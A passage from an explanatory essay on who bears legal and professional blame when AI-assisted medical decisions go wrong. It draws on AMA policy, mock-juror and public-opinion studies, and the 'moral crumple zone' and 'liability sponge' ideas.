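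NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November. The association will now seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable, instead of the physician, when a defective product harms a patient. Lawmakers should write the first protection so that it covers an oncologist who rejects a correct draft of 375 mg because she has examined the patient, but not one who rejects the draft unread and types in last month's dose. The AMA represents the physicians who would benefit. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but hospitals and developers would presumably propose different rules.

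On 12 November, the AMA and FSMB released the proceedings of their joint forum on accountability and responsibility for AI, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026).

### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Tacconelli and colleagues explain that negligence cases over medical AI are still too few to study. Most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of public view, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers therefore ask volunteers to judge invented cases.

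In the experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer, suffers harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant read one of the four versions, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The researchers were repeating a study of 2,000 American adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts often leave the question to a jury.

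| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose given | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

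The first two rows describe doctors who gave the same standard dose. The Americans rated these doctors 0.42 points higher when they agreed with the AI, and the difference was the same for doctors who gave a nonstandard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one added only 0.29 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it. So these potential jurors gave agreement with the AI at least as much weight as agreement with ordinary medical practice.

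The differences are small, and even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint. Participants judged a doctor who accepted or rejected advice, but they weren't told the facts that would matter most in the 575 mg case, that the AI had used an old blood test and that the doctor had failed to look at a new one. A jury that heard those facts could easily be much harsher. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from following AI, and that doctors have a strong incentive to follow it when it recommends standard care.

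Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* with more than 1,300 participants, who judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI. The same team found that participants were more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with the AI, and also when participants learned the AI's error rates. Error rates are useful evidence for a doctor, because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm looks much less careless if the software raises 20 false alarms for every real bleed.

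In a follow-up, *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought he failed to meet his duty of care when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice, although he missed the bleed in both versions.

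An oncologist who calculated the dose herself before opening the draft would create a similar record of independent work, but it is uncertain whether that record would protect her as much. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality. The carboplatin case is closer to that situation because the AI was wrong.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that these attitudes push radiologists to go along with the AI, because a doctor who wrongly disagrees with it will have that disagreement used against her. Patients then pay for the extra scans and tests.

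### How the public judges hospitals

Two studies in *npj Digital Public Health* examined how people judge the hospital instead of the doctor. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) first asked 299 people, nearly all in the United Kingdom, how responsible a hospital was for an adverse event. The average score was 5.80 when AI had acted alone, 5.10 when a physician had worked with AI, and 4.67 when a physician had worked without it. Participants' willingness to complain or take legal action followed the same order.

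The second study, with 602 people, divided physician-AI collaboration into three kinds. Higher scores again mean a stronger reaction against the hospital.

| Who handled the case | Hospital responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| "Autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| "Sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
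| "Interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration clearly lowered the hospital's responsibility score, bringing it almost to the level for a physician alone. With the other two kinds of collaboration, people held the hospital about as responsible as if the AI had acted by itself. The score for legal action also fell with interactive collaboration, from 4.62 to 4.09, but a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.068).

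The University of Cambridge, where the research began, concludes that physicians' oversight should be visible and meaningful. Hospitals may find it cheaper to make it only visible. A photograph of a doctor studying a screen might reassure the public as much as three more minutes of review per draft, but it would not make the dose any safer. The scores also measure only how much people blamed the hospital, so they don't show whether people who blamed it less after interactive collaboration blamed nobody or blamed the physician instead.

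### The moral crumple zone

That second possibility resembles an argument by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

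*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) applies a closely related idea from Elish and Tim Hwang, the "liability sponge", to medicine. In its hypothetical example, a clinic buys a fast and accurate AI system and tells its physicians to review the output instead of assessing each patient fully. Because reviewing is quicker, the clinic also gives them more patients, and soon they only have time to accept what the system suggests. When the system makes a mistake, a court can still divide liability among several parties, but the physician may receive a larger share than her real part in the decision warrants. Some of that share properly belongs to the clinic, which designed the workflow.

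The claim about control is convincing, given the example of the oncologist who has half an hour for 40 drafts. Cognizant adds that clinicians are hard to hold accountable for hidden defects if they can't see how confident the system is.

The claim about blame has more mixed support. In its favour, *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions. Yet Choi and colleagues found that AI increased the blame on hospitals. The mock-juror studies fit Elish's argument even less well. Jurors generally treated a doctor who followed the AI more favourably than one who overruled it, so following it gave her some protection. The doctor most at risk was an active decision-maker who used her own judgement and turned out to be wrong.

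Decided cases don't settle who is responsible either. The licence in *Sampson v. HeartWise* left final decisions to the clinic, which seems to shift blame for the software's failures onto the clinic, but the court did not rule on whether the doctors were negligent.

*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* examined 17 disputes over AI-assisted diagnosis in children and judged that 11 had put liability in the wrong place. Some of the 11 blamed a medical institution for a defective algorithm, and others blamed the developer for the way staff had used it. The numbers may be unreliable, because the text counts 12 of the 17 disputes as misdiagnosis while the table classifies all 17 that way. Still, the mistakes in both directions suggest that blame does not always fall on the nearest human.

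Clinicians may act as the crumple zone by bearing the professional consequences of harm rather than the damages. An employed oncologist seldom pays damages herself, because her insurer or the hospital does. But she can't pass on the board's investigation, the entry in the data bank or the questions at her next application for privileges. The developer's engineer who left the date off the screen has no professional licence and faces none of these.
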